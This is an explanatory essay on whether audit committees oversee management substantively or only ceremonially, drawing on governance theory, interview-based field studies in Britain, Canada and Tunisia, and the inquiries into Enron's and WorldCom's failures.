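# Substantive versus ceremonial oversight by audit committees

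## What audit committees do, and how ceremony is told from oversight

An audit committee is a small group of outside directors, board members who hold no management job in the company. They oversee its accounts, its auditors and its internal controls, which are checks against error and theft, such as requiring a second signature on a payment. Listed companies in the United States must have an audit committee, and investors rely on it for some assurance that someone other than the managers has examined the figures closely. Researchers have long disagreed about whether these committees question managers closely or simply approve whatever they are given. The same doubt now applies to the committees that some AI developers have set up to oversee the safety of their models, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

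Oversight is substantive when committee members get information that management did not select, test it, and can change the outcome. It is ceremonial when they follow the required procedures but leave management's decisions unchanged.

### The people

American stock exchanges require an audit committee to have at least three members, all independent and able to read financial statements, and one with accounting or financial-management expertise, as DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues noted in *Audit Committee Effectiveness* (2002). One member chairs the committee and usually keeps in touch with the finance staff and the auditors between meetings.

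The audit committee deals with management and two sets of auditors. The chief executive runs the company. The chief financial officer (CFO) runs the department that prepares the accounts and is the executive the committee sees most. The external auditor is an independent accounting firm that examines the accounts and reports on them. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and report to both management and the committee.

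Audit committee members, external auditors and senior managers all judge one another. Brennan and Kirwan (2015), in *Audit Committees*, a review of research on what the committees do, call this a "guardianship circle". Committee members assess the auditors and senior executives. The external auditor considers the committee's competence when planning the audit. Senior managers give opinions of the committee's members when the board evaluates itself, so members oversee people whose opinions can affect their own evaluations.

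Members also start at a disadvantage, however good their character. They meet only occasionally, work from what DeZoort and colleagues call "complex but limited second-hand information", and know less than management about the company's operations, controls and reporting.

### A year of meetings, and who writes the papers

Schedules vary by company, but most audit committees meet at least once a quarter because their work follows the financial reporting schedule. One example is an American company whose year ends in December.

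In spring the committee looks at the first-quarter accounts, which the CFO's staff prepared, and at the plan for the coming audit, which the external auditor wrote after talking to the CFO's staff. It also approves the auditor's services. Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires the committee to approve in advance all audit work and, apart from small items, any other permitted work the auditor does for the company. The committee may delegate this to one independent member, who reports each decision at the next scheduled meeting.

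In summer the committee receives the second-quarter accounts, again from the CFO, and a report from internal audit on what its checks found and whether managers have fixed earlier problems. Internal auditors write the findings, and the managers of the departments they examined normally write the replies.

By autumn, the year's hard accounting questions are becoming clear, such as how much an acquired business is still worth, how many customers will fail to pay, and whether a sale belongs in this year or the next. The CFO's staff typically write the memorandum that explains management's answers. Internal audit proposes its plan for the following year, and the external auditor gives its first impression of how the audit is going.

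The committee's heaviest meeting is in late winter, when it reviews the annual accounts. Management supplies the statements and its assessment of the controls. The external auditor supplies a separate report, which the U.S. Code requires to cover the critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments the auditor discussed with management, the treatment the auditor prefers, and other important written communications between the two, such as a list of errors that management left uncorrected. Committees commonly use part of this meeting for a private session with the auditor, without management in the room. The committee then recommends that the board include the audited statements in the annual report.

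The audit committee's yearly report to shareholders must state that the committee reviewed the accounts with management and the auditor, discussed the matters that auditing standards require, received the auditor's letter on its independence, and made its recommendation to the board. For *Imitation without Intention* (2025), Cunningham, Stein and colleagues interviewed general counsels, corporate secretaries and CFOs who prepare these disclosures. The committee has the final say on the text but drafts it jointly with the company's officers.

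Over the year, management writes most of the pre-read, the papers that members receive before a meeting. The external auditor is the only regular author from outside the company, and much of what it must report concerns its conversations with management.

### The powers in Section 301

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the external auditor, which must report directly to it. The committee is also responsible for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management about accounting. Every member must sit on the board and may take no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company except pay for board and committee service. The committee must set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees. It may hire its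 own lawyers and other advisers, and it decides how much funding the company must provide to pay them and the auditor. The SEC, the US securities regulator, applies these requirements through the stock exchanges, which may not list a company that fails to comply.

### Two theories of what the committee is for

Agency theory starts from the fact that shareholders own a company while managers run it. Managers know more than the owners and may use that advantage for themselves, for instance by booking a sale early to reach a bonus. Outside directors exist to watch the managers. If an audit committee works this way, an observer at a meeting should see members treat management's papers as the claims of an interested party, spend most of their time on the figures where managers have most discretion, ask the auditor for a second account of the same events, and occasionally send something back.

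Institutional theory gives a different reason for the committee's existence. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects proper organisations to have them. A hospital or a company that has the expected departments and procedures gains legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not those structures improve its work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and following them to the letter gets in the way of the work. Since the organisation would lose legitimacy by dropping the structure, it keeps the structure but departs from it in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal structure and practice decoupling.

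Trust holds a decoupled organisation together. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they avoid or overlook signs to the contrary. Inspection threatens this arrangement because checking implies doubt and may reveal the gap between formal structure and actual practice. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum and make the rest ceremonial. They expected outsiders, including boards of trustees and accrediting agencies, to go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is easier and safer than checking.

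Meyer and Rowan drew their examples mostly from schools, hospitals and public agencies, but their argument applies fairly well to audit committees. An audit committee's work is inspection, which the theory expects to become ceremonial. Its output is also hard to measure, because a prevented fraud leaves no trace, and Meyer and Rowan thought ceremony was strongest where nobody can measure output. If the theory holds, an observer should see full attendance, complete papers, questions with ready answers, and approval on schedule. The committee would divide its attention more by the list of required items than by the size of the risk. Real disagreements would be settled before the meeting, and committees at very different companies would look much alike.

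Directors can be sincere under either theory. A conscientious director who reads every page can sit on a ceremonial committee without knowing it. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith that ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse.

The visible features of an audit committee don't show whether its oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Agency theory recommends independent members, a written charter, regular meetings and full minutes, and institutional theory predicts that companies will display the same things. Cunningham and colleagues found this problem in what committees publish about themselves. Of 29 American companies, 13 disclosed only the regulator's minimum, and 14 added wording that followed their peers or templates from the accounting profession. Only two tried to tell investors something particular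 about their own committee, and the researchers had recruited those two deliberately, so the true share is probably smaller. The investment professionals they interviewed could not tell symbolic from substantive oversight by reading the disclosures.

Most researchers have assumed the agency view. Brennan and Kirwan counted four exceptions among the 20 studies they reviewed. In one of these, *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) compared both theories with their interviews of committee members and concluded that neither fully explains what the members told them.

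### Monitoring and oversight

Brennan and Kirwan add that the agency view has led people to expect too much of audit committees. Writers on the subject use "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Brennan and Kirwan consider oversight the weaker term and better suited to a committee that advises and supports its board. Calling members monitors creates an expectation gap, because the public imagines powers and knowledge that a few part-time directors do not have, and blames them accordingly.

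The distinction helps guard against unfairly faulting a committee for not rechecking the ledgers, which is the auditors' work. But "advisory" describes only part of what an American committee does. It makes recommendations to the board on the accounts, while it makes its own decisions about the external auditor, for whom Section 301 makes it "directly responsible". It is reasonable to expect more of a committee where the decision is its own.

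### Five tests

Both theories predict the same outward forms, so only evidence on points where their predictions differ can distinguish them. Five questions apply to any committee.

1. Who sets the agenda? Agenda control is the power to decide which matters reach the committee, in what order and with how much time. A chair who merely signs a list that the CFO drew up does not have it. One finance director told the British researcher Laura Spira, who saw the meetings largely as ceremony, of management trying to control the committee by manipulating the agenda, and of external auditors pushing the other way. The worry is familiar to practitioners too. At a symposium whose notes the Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body close to the audit profession, published, one suggestion was that committees be more proactive in setting their own agendas. The telling sign is an item that management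 did not propose.

2. What information reaches members other than through management? Private sessions, the complaints channel, the auditor's own report and the committee's own advisers all count, provided that members use them. Much can pass the committee by. In British research that Brennan and Kirwan summarise, the committee took no part in a quarter of the discussions on audit issues and 35% of those on financial reporting issues, which the finance director and the audit partner settled between themselves. Some of those matters were surely too small to need a committee, but members who never hear of a discussion cannot judge whether it was.

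3. How much time do members have? This means hours in the meeting and days with the papers beforehand, set against the amount of material. A commission of the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American directors' body, suggested four half-day meetings a year in 2000, which comes to perhaps sixteen hours. Time guarantees nothing, but a committee without it cannot test what it hears.

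4. Do questions change anything? Asking is cheap, and a ceremonial committee asks plenty. What counts is the sequel: a different figure, a clearer disclosure, extra work by the auditor, or a paper that comes back to the next meeting because the first answer was not good enough.

5. Does the committee ever refuse or delay? A committee that has never withheld or postponed an approval may have been ratifying all along.

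A record without refusals is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence by itself. Canadian committee members told the researchers Yves Gendron and Jean Bédard that they did not have difficult disputes to arbitrate. The members attributed this to their own power, saying that managers and auditors settled in private first because they knew the committee stood behind them. They may be right, since a court that hears few cases can still influence how people settle. But the record would look the same if the CFO and the auditor settled matters to suit themselves and the committee learned of it afterwards. Only the people in the private discussion can say which happened, so the useful evidence is an account from a CFO or an audit partner of changing position because of what the committee would think.

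Section 301 gives the committee sources of information outside management and real authority over the auditor. It does not specify who sets the agenda or how many hours members spend on the work. A company can comply with every clause and still have a committee that meets four times a year for two hours and sees only what the CFO chooses to show it.

### How researchers know what they know

Very few outsiders have watched an audit committee at work. Researchers have observed, recorded and filmed meetings of full boards, but evidence on audit committees comes mainly from asking people. Brennan and Kirwan reviewed 20 studies, which they chose for what they could show about practice. Seven used questionnaires, six used in-depth interviews, and five were field or case studies that also relied on interviews. One combined a survey with a focus group, and one analysed documents.

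Interviews can explain how things happen, such as who telephones whom before a meeting or why a question went unasked. But members are describing their own diligence, and few will tell a stranger that they skim the papers. The companies that let researchers in are also likely to be those that are proud of their committees. Both biases make committees look better, so an admission that the real decision was made earlier and elsewhere deserves more weight than a report of robust discussion. Auditors attend the same meetings and can offer a check on what members say, though they have their own reputation to protect and work for the committee they are describing.

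Surveys cover more people than interviews can, but in less detail. Brennan and Kirwan point to a questionnaire among 65 chief internal auditors in Singapore that reduced a working relationship to a scale from "Excellent" to "Poor". Surveys also rely on self-report. In *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* (2021), members reported that committees spend the most time on monitoring activities and the general control environment, and the least on information and communication and on control activities related to revenue. These answers reflect what members remember or care to report, since no one measured the time. The ranking is still informative, because people with an interest in looking thorough have little reason to invent a low score for controls over revenue.

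*Audit Committee Member Support for Proposed Audit Adjustments* describes an experiment in which 131 real committee members judged the same invented case, with one or two facts altered to show which made a difference. Members were more likely to recommend a correction to the accounts when the auditor had argued for it consistently, and when the correction concerned annual statements. Members who were certified public accountants were less likely to recommend it. The experiment is good evidence of how members reason when they are alone with a case, but it cannot reproduce a meeting with a chief executive they have known for ten years.

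Studies of company data compare hundreds or thousands of firms and don't rely on interviewees, who may tell researchers what they want to hear. Carcello, Hermanson and Ye (2011), in *Corporate governance research in accounting and auditing*, reviewed this work and found that good governance "on paper", such as having independent and expert members, is consistently associated with better accounting and auditing outcomes. This counts against the view that such formal features are empty. It does not show that the committee caused the better accounts, since a well-run company may both appoint expert directors and keep honest books. The data also show that a member is an accountant and that the committee met eight times, but not what the accountant asked in those meetings.

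Official inquiries provide more detail than any other method on audit committees' agendas, briefings and use of time. After a collapse, investigators can obtain minutes, emails and sworn testimony, and can compare the length of a meeting with what members were told in it. But the sample consists entirely of failures. Because investigators know the outcome, they readily notice a warning that looked like one line among hundreds at the time. They also seldom examine committees that worked from equally thin papers at companies where nothing went wrong.

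## Inside the meeting: field studies in Britain, Canada and Tunisia

In the mid-1990s Laura Spira asked the chairmen of large British companies to let her sit in on their audit committees, and they always refused. Henry Morton, who chaired the audit committee at Runic (both names are pseudonyms), gave a reason when he said that members decide borderline cases and sometimes later find that they decided wrongly. An internal auditor at another company told Spira that she would not have understood the jargon.

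For her thesis, *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework* (1998), Spira interviewed people who attended audit committee meetings. The Cadbury Committee, which reviewed how British companies govern themselves, had recommended audit committees in 1992, and by June 1995 almost every company in the FT-SE 350 share index had one. Spira's interviewees approved of them, but several thought that no committee would have stopped Robert Maxwell, the publisher who had plundered his companies' pension funds. She wanted to know how people make a committee work when they doubt that it can do what is promised in the official reports.

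Between February 1994 and October 1996 she interviewed 21 people, mostly committee chairs, finance directors (the British equivalent of the CFO), and external and internal auditors. Twelve of them worked with one of five companies, and the other nine drew on wider experience. The interviewees also described committees at 29 other companies. Runic gave her copies of its minutes, and two other companies let her read theirs under supervision.

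Spira found her interviewees largely through personal contacts and introductions. She also wrote to the chairmen of six companies that an accounting firm had picked out for their governance reporting, but none took part. Her interviewees told many stories about committees that rubber-stamped whatever came before them, always at companies other than their own.

People who attended the same meetings disagreed about what happened in them. Runic's head of internal audit complained that the committee put his reports low on the agenda and barely discussed them, but according to the minutes, internal audit dominated the discussion. Runic's finance director checked the minutes, so they aren't a neutral record either.

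### Who steers the committee

That finance director, Max Tinker, drew up the committee's agenda himself and called this "probably the most powerful single tool" for controlling the meeting. He also talked to the committee's chair beforehand, because people tend to agree with you when you talk to them. The one serious limit he saw was the external auditors' own memorandum to the committee about the accounts. Once the auditors had called a point important, he could not leave it out or belittle it.

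The auditors could force an item onto the agenda, but their memorandum was a weaker check on management than it sounds, because they went through it with the company's chairman and chief executive before the committee saw it. Tinker also had input. At Glengarry, another of the five companies, the auditors likewise submitted no paper until management had agreed the facts in it. This is reasonable, since it keeps the committee from spending time on factual mistakes, but it also lets executives see the auditors' points early and prepare a reply.

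Harrier's finance director, Roy Milford, had even more control. He effectively ran the agenda, the minutes and the supply of information. The committee's chair lived in New York and flew in for board meetings, and Milford usually met her at Heathrow and briefed her in the car into London. But she refused when he suggested trimming the list of attendees, although about sixteen people had attended the last meeting and only a handful were outside directors. He believed she suspected him of trying to keep someone out.

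The gap between the committee meeting and the board meeting matters as well. Scrimshaw's committee used to meet at nine in the morning and the full board at ten, so a member who raised a hard question could not get an answer before the board met. The company later put a few days between the two meetings. Runic left about a week, which Tinker liked because it gave the executives time to find new arguments.

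Spira cites a 1992 survey in which audit committees met for an average of seven hours a year. Meeting time has since risen, at least among well-resourced companies. Most of the committee chairs in Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024) reported 15 to 25 hours a year, and a few reported more than 40. Some whose regular meetings lasted four or five hours still struggled to cover the agenda. Setting the order of the agenda therefore remains an advantage even in longer meetings, because the last items still get too little time.

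Spira also asked where people sat. Tinker said that at Runic the company's chairman, who was not on the committee, sat on its side of the table, while one committee member sat on the other side. Questions then came from all directions, and an observer would have had trouble telling who was overseeing whom. Tinker preferred a clear separation between the two groups. Morton said the company wanted to avoid an adversarial arrangement.

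I would put much less weight on the seating than on the agenda.

Two Glengarry interviewees gave different accounts of the seating at the same meetings, and most people had never thought about the seating. Tinker's account of the agenda is better evidence because he was describing his own power over a committee that was supposed to check him.

### Questions, private sessions and comfort

In meetings, audit committee members mainly ask questions, and Spira and the Canadian researchers disagree about what the questions are for.

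Spira sorts questions by how much trouble they cause. The easiest are already answered in the papers. Others need an answer that management has ready but has not written down. The hardest are those management is unprepared for, so someone has to go and find out. Her interviewees described few of the hardest kind, and the internal auditors in particular wished for more. Tinker recalled members asking why a foreign-exchange risk ranked so low, and he replied that it was all under control. The deputy chairman of Hobson, a large conglomerate, also chaired the audit committee of another company. When Spira asked him whether that company had an internal audit department, he said, "I don't know – there may be one." His answer is a very clear sign of ceremonial oversight, because overseeing internal audit is a central part of the job.

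Gendron, Bédard and Gosselin reached a more favourable view in *Getting Inside the Black Box* (2004), a study of three Canadian public companies whose audit committees had a reputation for being effective. They too interviewed people who attended the meetings. Members concentrated on the accuracy of the accounts, the wording of financial reports, the effectiveness of internal controls and the quality of the auditors' work. A key part of their work was asking managers and auditors challenging questions and assessing the answers. Because members became comfortable after assessing those answers, the researchers concluded that the meetings were more than rituals.

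Both studies also covered private sessions with the auditors. Spira's interviewees made these sound uneventful. Morton said nothing particularly important came out of them. Ronald Roberts, Runic's external audit partner, would have been surprised to have an urgent issue that he could not raise in front of the executives, and he thought the sessions helped the committee more than him. Scrimshaw's finance director called the private session one "we allow", as if management could decide whether to permit it. At Harrier, Milford tended to stay in the room during the private session.

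Bob Cunningham, an experienced committee chair who had sat on the Cadbury Committee, took the private sessions far more seriously. He normally saw the auditors alone before the meeting, and he believed this direct contact deterred fraud and incompetence. Holding private sessions regularly is useful even when a given session produces nothing, because an auditor with bad news doesn't have to ask for a special meeting, which would alert management.

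Spira's interviewees often used the word "comfort", by which they meant roughly the confidence that no nasty surprise was coming. In her account, committee members show their independence by asking questions, and their agreement carries more weight because they have asked. The agreement makes them comfortable, and they pass that comfort to the board, which passes it to investors and lenders through the annual report. Spira adapted the idea from earlier research on auditors, who also spoke of getting comfortable with a client's figures.

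Comfort feels the same whether or not it is justified. Ken Palmer, an audit partner, told Spira that he judged a committee partly by the lack of surprises and the degree of comfort. A committee that management had thoroughly misled would pass both tests until the truth came out.

### The disclosure dispute at Runic

Spira's most detailed case is an argument about a note in Runic's accounts. The company sold expensive specialised products and gave guarantees to help finance some sales. If a customer failed, Runic could lose money, though it could recover some of it from the goods, which served as security. For years the accounts had shown the possible loss net of the goods' value. By the mid-1990s second-hand values were falling and more customers were in trouble.

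Members of the audit committee wanted Runic to publish the gross figure, with nothing subtracted. The keenest were an American director, who worried about lawsuits, and a banker, who wanted to know the full exposure. Tinker objected that the gross figure was large enough to frighten people. He also thought it meaningless, because it assumed that the goods were worth nothing. British accounting rules did not settle the matter. The auditors initially preferred the gross figure but later agreed to management's compromise, which was to publish the net figure and state how much it would rise if the goods lost 20% of their value.

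The committee did not give in. At its meeting in March 1995, one member argued that the 20% example produced a spurious number that readers could misinterpret. The meeting ended without agreement. The executives wavered over the following week and at one point intended to publish the gross figure. They had returned to the compromise by the time the board met, and the board adopted it, although not every director agreed.

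This was substantive oversight by most of the tests in the previous section. Members raised a matter that management would rather have left alone, rejected the first answer and forced a debate at the full board. They lost the argument over the gross figure, but shareholders received information that was missing from earlier accounts.

Spira is more interested in how the auditors came to change sides. Tinker said that the decisive argument was about what shareholders and bankers wanted to know, but Spira found no sign that anyone had asked the shareholders. Roberts did not explain the change. He had known Tinker for years, and he and Morton also worked together at another company, where Morton chaired the audit committee and Roberts's firm did the audit. Morton would not discuss the dispute. Spira's evidence does not show whether these friendships influenced the outcome or the auditors simply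 found the compromise reasonable.

### What happens between meetings

By 2004 there was still little direct evidence of what audit committees achieved. Turley and Zaman reviewed the research that year in *The Corporate Governance Effects of Audit Committees*. They considered the difference that committees make in practice the most fundamental open question and called for more field studies. They then did a British case study, interviewing a committee's chair, the internal and external auditors, and senior managers. In *Audit committee effectiveness: informal processes and behavioural effects* (2007), they found that the committee's most significant effects came outside its formal meetings and procedures, and that informal contacts among the people involved shaped its influence.

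Turley and Zaman report that people inside the company used the committee as a threat, an ally and an arbiter. Spira's interviews contain examples of each. Runic's committee would summon division heads to explain recurring problems, and Tinker compared this to appearing before a parliamentary select committee, where nobody can get away with making up the answer. The chair of Glengarry's committee had been a finance director, and his audit committee at the time would back him when he had trouble getting managers to accept financial controls. In the Runic dispute, the committee acted as an arbiter but had strong views of its own.

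Turley and Zaman also suggest that a committee may matter most in unusual situations. If so, a researcher who observes ordinary meetings could easily underrate it. Counting meetings or reading minutes would also miss much of its influence, including its effect on disputes settled before they reach the committee.

But informal contact helps management as much as it helps the committee. The chairs in Tapestry Networks' *Effective audit committee leadership* (2020) prepared by consulting management, other directors and the external auditor, often well before a meeting. A chair who does this learns about problems early, but Tinker used the same kind of conversation to bring his own chair round to his point of view. The important questions are whether the chair also hears from people management did not choose, and whether the other members learn what the chair was told.

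Informal influence was important in Tunisia as well. For *Audit committee role*, Oussii, Klibi and Ouertani (2019) interviewed 33 people who attended audit committee meetings at listed companies. They found that the chair had the most effect through informal meetings and conversations. They also found that the committees lacked the means to achieve the objectives set by law, which was likely to make their work ceremonial or symbolic.

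Oversight can therefore become ceremonial without any manoeuvring by a finance director. If a law gives a committee a large task and too little to do it with, even diligent members may be able to complete only the visible parts. Bertrand Malsch, a Canadian researcher, has a milder version of this worry about Canada. In Smith School of Business's *The Illusion of Control at the Heart of Auditing*, he says that the vast majority of committees at Canadian listed companies act in good faith and do a good job, but he is more concerned about the expectation gap, which he traces to the promises made in regulation.

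### Different behaviour, or different readings?

Spira and the Canadian researchers probably did hear about somewhat different behaviour. The Canadians chose committees with a reputation for effectiveness, while Spira took the companies she could get, including Harrier, whose deputy chairman called audit committees a complete waste of time. Many British committees were also new. Spira distinguishes active committees, which mostly predated the Cadbury report and wrote their own terms of reference, from passive ones, which companies set up in response to the report and which were content with whatever management gave them.

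Yet much of the disagreement is about interpretation. Neither team watched a meeting, and both heard that members ask questions, listen to the answers and end up comfortable. Scrimshaw's finance director, for example, tried to shorten the committee's papers by sending a summary and offering the detail on request, but all the members asked for the detail. Spira takes this as a sign that they found a large volume of paper reassuring, though they may equally have wanted to check what he had left out. Knowing what they did with the extra pages would help settle the question, but nobody recorded it.

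Spira's approach also makes her reading hard to refute. She used actor-network theory, a branch of sociology that studies how people recruit allies and hold alliances together. On this view, a searching question displays independence better than a feeble one, so evidence that members were diligent only shows that the performance was more convincing. She concedes that the Runic dispute can be read as an audit committee doing exactly what the Cadbury report intended. She seems right about this, and the Canadian team might have reported the case as a success.

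Two of the same researchers helped to expose a weakness in the Canadian evidence. Gendron and Bédard (2006), in *On the constitution of audit committee effectiveness*, asked how people who attend meetings come to believe that their committee is effective. The belief rested partly on the substance of the committee's work, but also on members' backgrounds and the ceremonial features of the meetings. Reputation is therefore an imperfect way to choose effective committees, since well-conducted ceremony can help to create a reputation for effectiveness.

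Later Canadian work is less favourable still. Tremblay and Gendron (2011), in *Governance prescriptions under trial*, studied how committee members received the rules and best-practice advice that followed the scandals of 2001 and 2002, including Enron's. They found that some of the compliance was superficial. The same committee can evidently be substantive in one part of its work, such as questioning managers, and ceremonial in another, such as adopting new requirements.

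### Whether a symbolic committee does any good

Spira sees some value in ceremony. In *Ceremonies of Governance* (1999), an article based on the same research, she argues that companies adopted audit committees so widely because visible concern for good governance reassures investors and lenders, whatever else the committee does. Her thesis cites a study in which bankers saw less risk in lending to a company when they knew it had an audit committee.

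That benefits the company, but it strengthens governance only if the committee also changes what people do. Spira gives some reasons to think it can. Managers prepare more carefully when they may have to explain themselves. Internal auditors can use the committee to get past people who ignore them, and one called it "another lever I can pull". When a Runic subsidiary refused to let the internal auditors in, the committee put on record that this was unacceptable. Glengarry had a billion pounds invested in a foreign subsidiary and little idea of what was happening there, and its committee kept pressing management to find out.

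She also reports some evidence that passive committees can become active over time. An incident at Scrimshaw suggests how. The company's papers were full of acronyms, and a new outside director asked at his first committee meeting what they meant. The other members, who had never dared to ask, were visibly relieved. Even a committee that exists mainly for show has meetings, papers and the right to ask questions, and one new member may be enough to put them to use.

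However, a symbolic committee can make everyone else less careful. Scrimshaw's finance director said the other executive directors saw the accounts as "not really our problem" as long as the people who had signed them, the auditor and the finance director were happy. Tinker thought that Runic's board would also rather leave such matters to the committee. If the committee has not looked closely, then nobody on the board has, and the board is more confident than it would have been without a committee.

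In nearly all the examples of useful pressure, it came from head office and fell on a division or a foreign subsidiary, and senior management had reason to welcome it. Problems at the top are harder to deal with. Morton told Spira about another public company, whose chairman held a lot of shares and still treated the business as his own. Morton insisted on an audit committee, which soon found matters that should have come to the board earlier. Morton resigned without going public because he thought a collapse in the share price would only hurt the shareholders.

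## Enron and WorldCom: qualified committees with little time

Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company, went bankrupt less than eight months apart in 2001 and 2002, after both had published badly misleading accounts. Later inquiries uncovered the audit committees' briefing papers, an auditor's handwritten notes for one meeting, and directors' estimates of the time they had spent on particular items.

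Enron's board commissioned the first inquiry, *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which concluded that the board had failed in its oversight duties. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations built on that work in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), interviewing 13 past and present directors and collecting more than a million pages of documents. The main source on WorldCom is also titled *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) and was written by three new directors who had no part in the events. They could not interview the chief executive, the CFO or anyone from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited both companies.

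### What Enron's auditor told the committee

Enron's audit committee had six members and plenty of expertise. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired it for more than ten years, was a former accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. John Wakeham was a chartered accountant who chaired another company's audit committee. The other members were Ronnie Chan, Wendy Gramm, Paulo Ferraz Pereira and John Mendelsohn. The Subcommittee thought that only Mendelsohn, the president of a cancer centre, had limited familiarity with complex accounting.

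The independence of Enron's audit committee was more doubtful than its qualifications. In 2000, Enron paid Wakeham $72,000 for consulting on top of his director's pay. Section 301 now forbids such consulting fees for audit committee members. Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had also given nearly $600,000 to Mendelsohn's cancer centre over five years.

Enron's board normally met five times a year, and its committees met for one to two hours each time. The audit committee therefore met for about five to ten hours a year, similar to the seven-hour average in the 1992 survey that Spira cited. Committee chairs settled the agenda with management by telephone, and management sent out the papers. The audit committee gave Andersen the chance to speak without management present, but no member ever telephoned the firm, and Jaedicke rarely had contact with it outside meetings.

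Andersen warned the committee. At a 90-minute meeting in London on 7 February 1999, members received a one-page sheet that gave four areas of Enron's accounting ratings of high, medium or low risk. Every area had at least one "high". Andersen's lawyers later explained that a high rating meant someone could later decide that the accounting broke the rules, even though Andersen supported it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had written on his copy of the talking points that many of the practices "push limits". A lawyer for another Andersen partner who attended the meeting confirmed that Duncan had told the committee this.

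Andersen did not recommend any change, and no committee member objected, asked for a second opinion or pressed for more cautious accounting. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

Jaedicke remembered these briefings differently. He testified that the committee knew about "high-risk and innovative transactions", but he did not recall hearing that the accounting pushed limits. When members asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, even in private session, "the usual expression was one of comfort". By 2002 both had good reason to favor their own version, because clear warnings would shift blame from Andersen to the committee. But the sheet with the ratings survives, and members had it in front of them.

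Andersen's ties to Enron help explain why the private sessions produced so little. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and Andersen had helped design some of the structures it later audited. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he said that such auditors "would not last very long".

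Andersen was more candid internally. It classed Enron as a "maximum" risk client in 1999 and 2000, and on 5 February 2001 fourteen of its partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's CFO, Andrew Fastow, and decided to keep it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an internal Andersen email that month suggested concerns about how Enron disclosed its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. A week after the email, the article reported, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure for adequacy.

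### The review of the CFO's partnerships

Fastow set up investment partnerships, known as LJM, that did business almost entirely with Enron. He managed and partly owned LJM, so he profited when Enron got a bad price, even though his duty as CFO was to get Enron the best price he could. Enron's code of conduct prohibited such arrangements, but the board made an exception for him three times in 1999 and 2000. It approved the first in a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant.

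One of Andersen's accounting specialists had privately asked Duncan why any director "in his or her right mind" would agree to this. Duncan replied that he shared the view and had made the board's approval a condition of Andersen's acceptance. Andersen's support reassured the directors, so the auditor and the board were each relying on the other as the safeguard.

The board tried to control the conflict by requiring senior officers to approve each deal between Enron and LJM and the audit committee to review the deals once a year. In February 2000 the committee received a single page listing eight deals, with a name, a rough dollar value and at most ten words of description for each. Members went through it with Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, in 15 to 30 minutes, or two to four minutes a deal. In February 2001 the committee received a two-page list of twelve deals and again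 discussed it for 15 to 30 minutes, or 1.25 to 2.5 minutes a deal. Powers and colleagues had heard that the reviews were even shorter, at 10 to 15 minutes.

Causey was also one of the officers who were supposed to approve the deals, so the committee was checking a control by listening to someone who helped operate it.

Committee members could have asked for the approval sheets, but none ever did. Each deal was supposed to have a sheet, usually only a few pages long, with signatures and a checklist on whether the price was fair. Powers and colleagues found that some deals had no sheet, some sheets lacked signatures, and some deals closed before the paperwork was finished, and the Subcommittee adopted these findings. In at least 13 cases, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow. A request for all twelve sheets would have exposed some of this, even to members with no accounting knowledge,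 because management could not have produced a complete set.

The largest item on the 2001 list, at $127 million, was "Raptors I, II, III, IV". These arrangements supposedly protected Enron against losses on its investments, although the protection depended mostly on Enron's own shares. Directors later insisted that they had known of only three Raptors, but nobody had asked why the list showed four.

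The board also did not find out what Fastow was earning from LJM. In October 2000 its finance committee asked the compensation committee to check. That committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, twice asked Enron's head of compensation about the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. He received no information and let the matter drop. A year later, after a newspaper article about Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director called Fastow, who told them he had made $45 million. The board put him on leave the next day.

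The same call in 2000 might not have worked, since Fastow was under no public pressure then. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, testified that Fastow had shown him a projection that month of about $5 million over five years. But the directors could have checked a written figure from Fastow, even a false one, against LJM's records.

### The directors' defence

All 13 directors the Subcommittee interviewed denied that the board had failed. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins. Director John Duncan testified that the board had asked probing questions and that management did not "tell the truth". Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, called a directorship a "part-time job" and said that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix "problems that have been concealed from us".

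Some information was concealed from Enron's outside directors. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, wrote to Lay that she was "incredibly nervous" about accounting scandals, and singled out the Raptors. The outside directors heard of her letter only in October, first in the audit committee and then at the full board. Vinson & Elkins presented it as a letter from an anonymous employee about dealings with related parties, and said a preliminary investigation had found nothing worth pursuing. According to the directors, nobody mentioned the Raptors. They did not see the letter until Enron was collapsing, and none of them had asked who wrote it.

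The Subcommittee accepted that Enron's managers had sometimes misled the board, but said that "much of what was wrong at Enron was not concealed". Directors did not know how much LJM was making, but they knew that the CFO was on both sides of its deals, because they had voted to allow it. They also knew that large sums were moving through the partnerships, so they knew enough to ask for the information they lacked.

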